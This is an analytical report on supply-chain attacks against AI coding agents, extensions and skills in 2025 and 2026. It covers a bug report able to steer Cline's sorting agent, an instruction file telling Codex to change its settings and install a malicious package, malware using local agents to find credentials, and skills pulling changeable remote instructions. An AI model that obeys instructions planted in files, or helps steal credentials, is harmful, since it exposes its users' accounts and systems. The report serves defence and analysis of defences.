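In July 2025 somebody added instructions to delete data to the VS Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The person who claimed responsibility submitted the change on 13 July, and it went out in the official release four days later, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). The extension had more than 964,000 installations, but that figure is not the number of people who received the altered version. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the incident to an access token with broader rights than it needed. The malicious code reached customers but never ran, because it contained a syntax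 error.

A month later, attackers used AI tools in an attack on Nx, a build tool with about six million installations a week. On 26 August 2025 they used a stolen npm token to publish malicious versions, which stayed up for four hours. Strumpflohner (2025), writing for the maintainers in *S1ngularity*, explains that the malware tried to use AI tools already on the victim's computer, such as Claude and Gemini. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the malware used them to search for sensitive files, and that the attackers stole thousands of developer credentials. Security software that would flag an unknown program for such a search may ignore a familiar coding agent.

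Attackers used the same method on the editor extension of Trivy, the vulnerability scanner. On 27 and 28 February 2026, they used a token stolen from the project to publish two altered versions on OpenVSX, an extension marketplace. VPNCentral's *Aqua Trivy Extension Hit by AI-Powered Supply Chain Attack* reports that the marketplace removed both on the 28th. The attack on Trivy's main program came three weeks later.

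Cline is a coding agent with more than five million installations. On 17 February 2026, someone used an npm token without permission to publish an altered version of its command-line program, which was available for about eight hours. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. OpenClaw is legitimate, but it can run commands, and these users had not asked for it. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's count of roughly 4,000 downloads.

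Another AI agent had exposed the token. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains that since December 2025 the company had used Claude to sort incoming bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could file. The wording of a report could make the agent run commands. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a store of files with the process that built Cline's releases and held the publishing credentials. Attackers exploited the same kind of sharing at TanStack three months later.

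The researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. But when it replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked eight days later.

The clearest case from the second half of 2026 involved Cursor, which makes an AI code editor with its own extension marketplace. On 29 October, the marketplace offered a tampered copy of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice* says at most 5,000 users were affected. The code tried to give the attackers lasting remote access. This failed on most machines because the code had errors and the attempt needed administrator rights, but the code still sent the attackers details of the computer and left their login key on it.

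Cursor removed the tampered copy, closed and rebuilt the whole marketplace, and had the attackers' server taken offline. Anthropic's own distribution was unaffected. Cursor's editor updates extensions automatically by default, according to *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), a Chinese summary of the reporting. Some victims therefore probably received the tampered copy just by leaving the editor open.

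CyberSec24's *Malicious Claude Code Extension Hit Up to 5,000 Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the intrusion began when attackers obtained an access key held by Fireworks AI, a supplier that ran AI models for Cursor. The key opened a store of records of past coding-agent sessions, some of which contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attackers used those credentials to enter more of Cursor's systems. Rojas's *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (2026) describes how they found a credential there that let them put files directly on the server that delivered the marketplace's extensions. Fewer than 0.05% of Cursor's users had session records in the exposed data.

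### A tool server that copied every email

In September 2025 a package called postmark-mcp appeared on npm. It let agents send email through the email service Postmark, but Postmark had not made the package. Postmark says the impostor built trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added a backdoor that secretly copied each email to an outside server.

The attacker released all 15 clean versions of the package within only about two days before adding malicious code. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. The package had 1,500 downloads a week, according to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*. Its victims chose the wrong package, as with a lookalike on npm, but anyone who had installed a clean version received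 the email-stealing code as an update.

The publisher deleted the package after the security company Koi contacted them. Users still had to remove their own copies, according to The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third party*.

### Skills that were bad from the start, and skills that changed

OpenClaw's users get add-ons, known as skills, from the public registry ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware's *ClawdBot skills ganked your crypto* found 28 malicious skills published there from 27 to 29 January 2026, and another 386 by 2 February. Most posed as tools for trading cryptocurrency and installed software that steals passwords.

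Koi's *ClawHavoc* first counted 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. By 16 February it had found 824 among more than 10,700, or about 8%. Li and colleagues cite a higher count of 1,184 by 5 February, from twelve publishers, one of whom was responsible for 677. That count may use different criteria or include skills that the registry had already removed. The security company ESET found a much lower share across the wider market. It analysed roughly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and judged just over 3,000 directly malicious, about one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

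These counts have the same weakness as the counts of malicious npm packages. Nearly all the ClawHub skills counted were fakes from the day they appeared, so they provide little evidence about hijacked updates.

A July 2026 campaign comes closer. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the genuine skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and listed them on the marketplace skills.sh under a nearly identical publisher name. The copies were still harmless on 5 July, but on 11 July the attacker added instructions that led agents to download and run a program that steals credentials. The copies were on the marketplace's trending list for much of July. The platforms removed them on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

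The marketplace showed more than 1.7 million installations by then. Zenity warns that this total includes repeat installations and adds together the counts for skills that refer to one another, so nobody knows how many people were affected. Most of the installations came after the skills had turned malicious. On 11 July the marketplace showed 46,600 installations for the six listed skills combined.

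The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Researchers spotted one within two hours and the other within one hour, but the skills went unreported for 22 days. This is only one attacker, and spotting the packages did not end the danger at once, since PyPI recorded downloads of both until 26 July. Still, the comparison is rare because the attacker and what was stolen were the same and only the channel differed. Many researchers scan new PyPI packages within minutes, while far fewer seem to scan skills. In this case, the harmful instruction was also in a secondary document that the agent opened only when it needed to install the tool.

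### What a user approves

Li and colleagues published their analysis of agent skills in April 2026 and later extended it to events up to August. They say the main weakness is that a user approves a skill based on what it declares it will do, but the skill can then direct the agent to do anything the agent can do on that machine, in every later session, without asking again. In December 2025 researchers demonstrated this with a skill that claimed to convert images but also ran ransomware.

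The user's approval also applies to the skill's name, not to a particular version. If attackers take over a trusted skill, their changes arrive as a routine update, and the permission the user gave to the old content still applies. Li and colleagues support this partly with the record of npm and PyPI. None of the seven incidents they analyse involved hijacking an established, genuine skill. The attacker owned the Paperclip copies from the start.

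Reviewing a skill before installing it can't guarantee that it's safe either, because the skill may fetch part of its contents later. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose files were harmless but told the agent to consult a web page the researchers controlled. Community reviewers accepted the skill, and it passed every scanner. The researchers then changed the page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. They also scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, or one in eight, relied on outside instructions that someone could change in this way.

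The same can happen when a skill's script installs a package without specifying a version, because a malicious release of that package will reach the agent even if nobody has changed the skill.

A skill is a set of ordinary files that users copy to their machines, and the standard also has no way to withdraw those copies when a marketplace deletes the original. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users had to remove July's malicious skills themselves. Copying can also protect users, since people who installed the Paperclip skills before 11 July and never updated them presumably kept the harmless version.

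### How agents differ from ordinary programs

Agents hold credentials because they need them to do their tasks. A malicious text editor has to look for passwords, but a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent has already logged in to. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, points out that this requires no conventional exploit. Agents also leave copies of credentials in their session records, as Cursor discovered. In the earlier formula for cascades, both the logged-in accounts and the copied credentials raise the share of infected machines that hold something useful for the next attack.

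Unlike ordinary programs, which treat a document as data, an AI agent may follow instructions it finds there, so text can carry an attack. This kind of attack, called prompt injection, could have let a bug report take control of Cline's sorting agent. Malware scanners that look for suspicious code can also miss a harmful skill, because its instructions can be plain text. Li and colleagues add that an agent sees a script's output but usually not the script itself, so it can't tell whether an image converter has also done something else.

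In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described a file of supposed engineering guidelines in a customer's Downloads folder. The file contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change its own settings and install a malicious npm package, according to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Forever's software blocked the installation, and npm has removed the package. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

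That case also shows how installing a package changes when an agent does it. A developer normally reads the package's name and sometimes checks who publishes it, while an agent can install it as a minor step in a longer task. Language models also sometimes invent plausible package names. Li and colleagues cite researchers who found skills that called for npm packages that did not exist until attackers registered them. Published figures on how often agents install malicious packages are lacking, so it is unclear whether they do so more often than hurried developers. But agents work faster and at all hours, so more installations happen in the first hours after a malicious release, when most of the damage occurs.

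### Do the defences work on agents?

Pinning a version helps only if the software checks that it received that version. In September 2026 Air Security disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI failed to do this for plugins, which are bundles of add-ons. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that a marketplace could pin a plugin to a reviewed state of its code, but the agents never confirmed that the files they received matched it. A pin can also point to malicious code. In a LinkedIn post quoted by ReversingLabs, Varun Sharma, who heads StepSecurity, described projects that had pinned Trivy's add-on to the attackers' code, in some cases because somebody had accepted an update bot's proposal.

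How well an approval step works depends on when people are asked to approve. Users approve a skill once. Coding agents often require approval for each command, but they exempt commands that seem harmless, and AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that an attacker could abuse some of those exemptions. People who face dozens of requests a day are also likely to stop reading them. Approval works better for the maker, because releases are rarer than commands. Since it was attacked, Nx has required a person to confirm every npm release with a second proof of identity. That rule did not cover Microsoft's separate marketplace, where in 2026 attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console, the project's extension with over 2.2 million installations, according to VPNCentral's *Compromised Nx Console extension stole developer and cloud secrets*.

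Restricted permissions have the best record, though the evidence is limited. The lack of administrator rights helped keep Cursor's attackers out of most machines. Claude Code can confine an agent to certain files and network addresses, but users have to switch this on. A skill's author can also list the tools it may use, but while Claude Code applies the list, Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it. Cline's sorting agent had narrow permissions, but they didn't help once it shared files with a more powerful process.

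The table gives a rough test of delays against the incidents, assuming that somebody would still have found each attack as quickly and that the wait started when the malicious content appeared.

| Case | Time available | Known reach | Would a seven-day wait have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Up to six days before AWS's warning | Not published; the code did not run | Yes, narrowly |
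| Nx, August 2025 | Four hours | Thousands of credentials stolen | Yes |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | At most two weeks | About 1,500 downloads a week | Unclear |
| Cline, February 2026 | Eight hours | About 4,000 downloads | Yes |
| Trivy extension, February 2026 | Under two days | Not published | Yes |
| Paperclip skills, July 2026 | 22 days | Over 1.7 million installations, many of them repeats | No |
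| Claude Code extension in Cursor, October 2026 | 11 hours | At most 5,000 users | Yes |

VS Code's default two-hour wait would not have avoided any of them. For skills, the wait also has to restart whenever the content changes, because a skill that has been public for a week may have become malicious an hour ago.

Agent programs need some updates immediately. Claude Code once had a flaw that let a malicious code repository run commands before the user had agreed to trust it, and only a new version fixed the flaw. Skill updates rarely contain such fixes, so users lose little by delaying them, as with model weights. A cooldown in the package manager covers any packages the agent installs through it. The cooldown works only if the agent can't change the setting, and the file found in the Downloads folder began with a request to change settings.

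Five of the seven attacks took place before the surge in AI-written fixes in April 2026, so faster patching can't explain them. Stolen tokens and credentials explain most of them. The more immediate concern is that attacks can spread more widely, because editors update extensions automatically and agents install packages without supervision.

Li and colleagues sort 19 kinds of attack on skills by how hard they are to prevent. Agent makers and marketplaces could act now against nine, including the hijacking of a skill's repository, for example by requiring publishers to sign their skills. Eight would need a change to the standard. The most relevant change would tie each approval to a fingerprint of the skill's contents, so that users would have to approve a skill again whenever it changed. To avoid a request at every update, Li and colleagues suggest asking only after large changes, but an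 attacker could then make small ones. A fingerprint also would not have detected Air Security's test, because the skill's own files never changed. The other two kinds, harmful instructions written into a skill and copies that remain after its removal, have no known solution.
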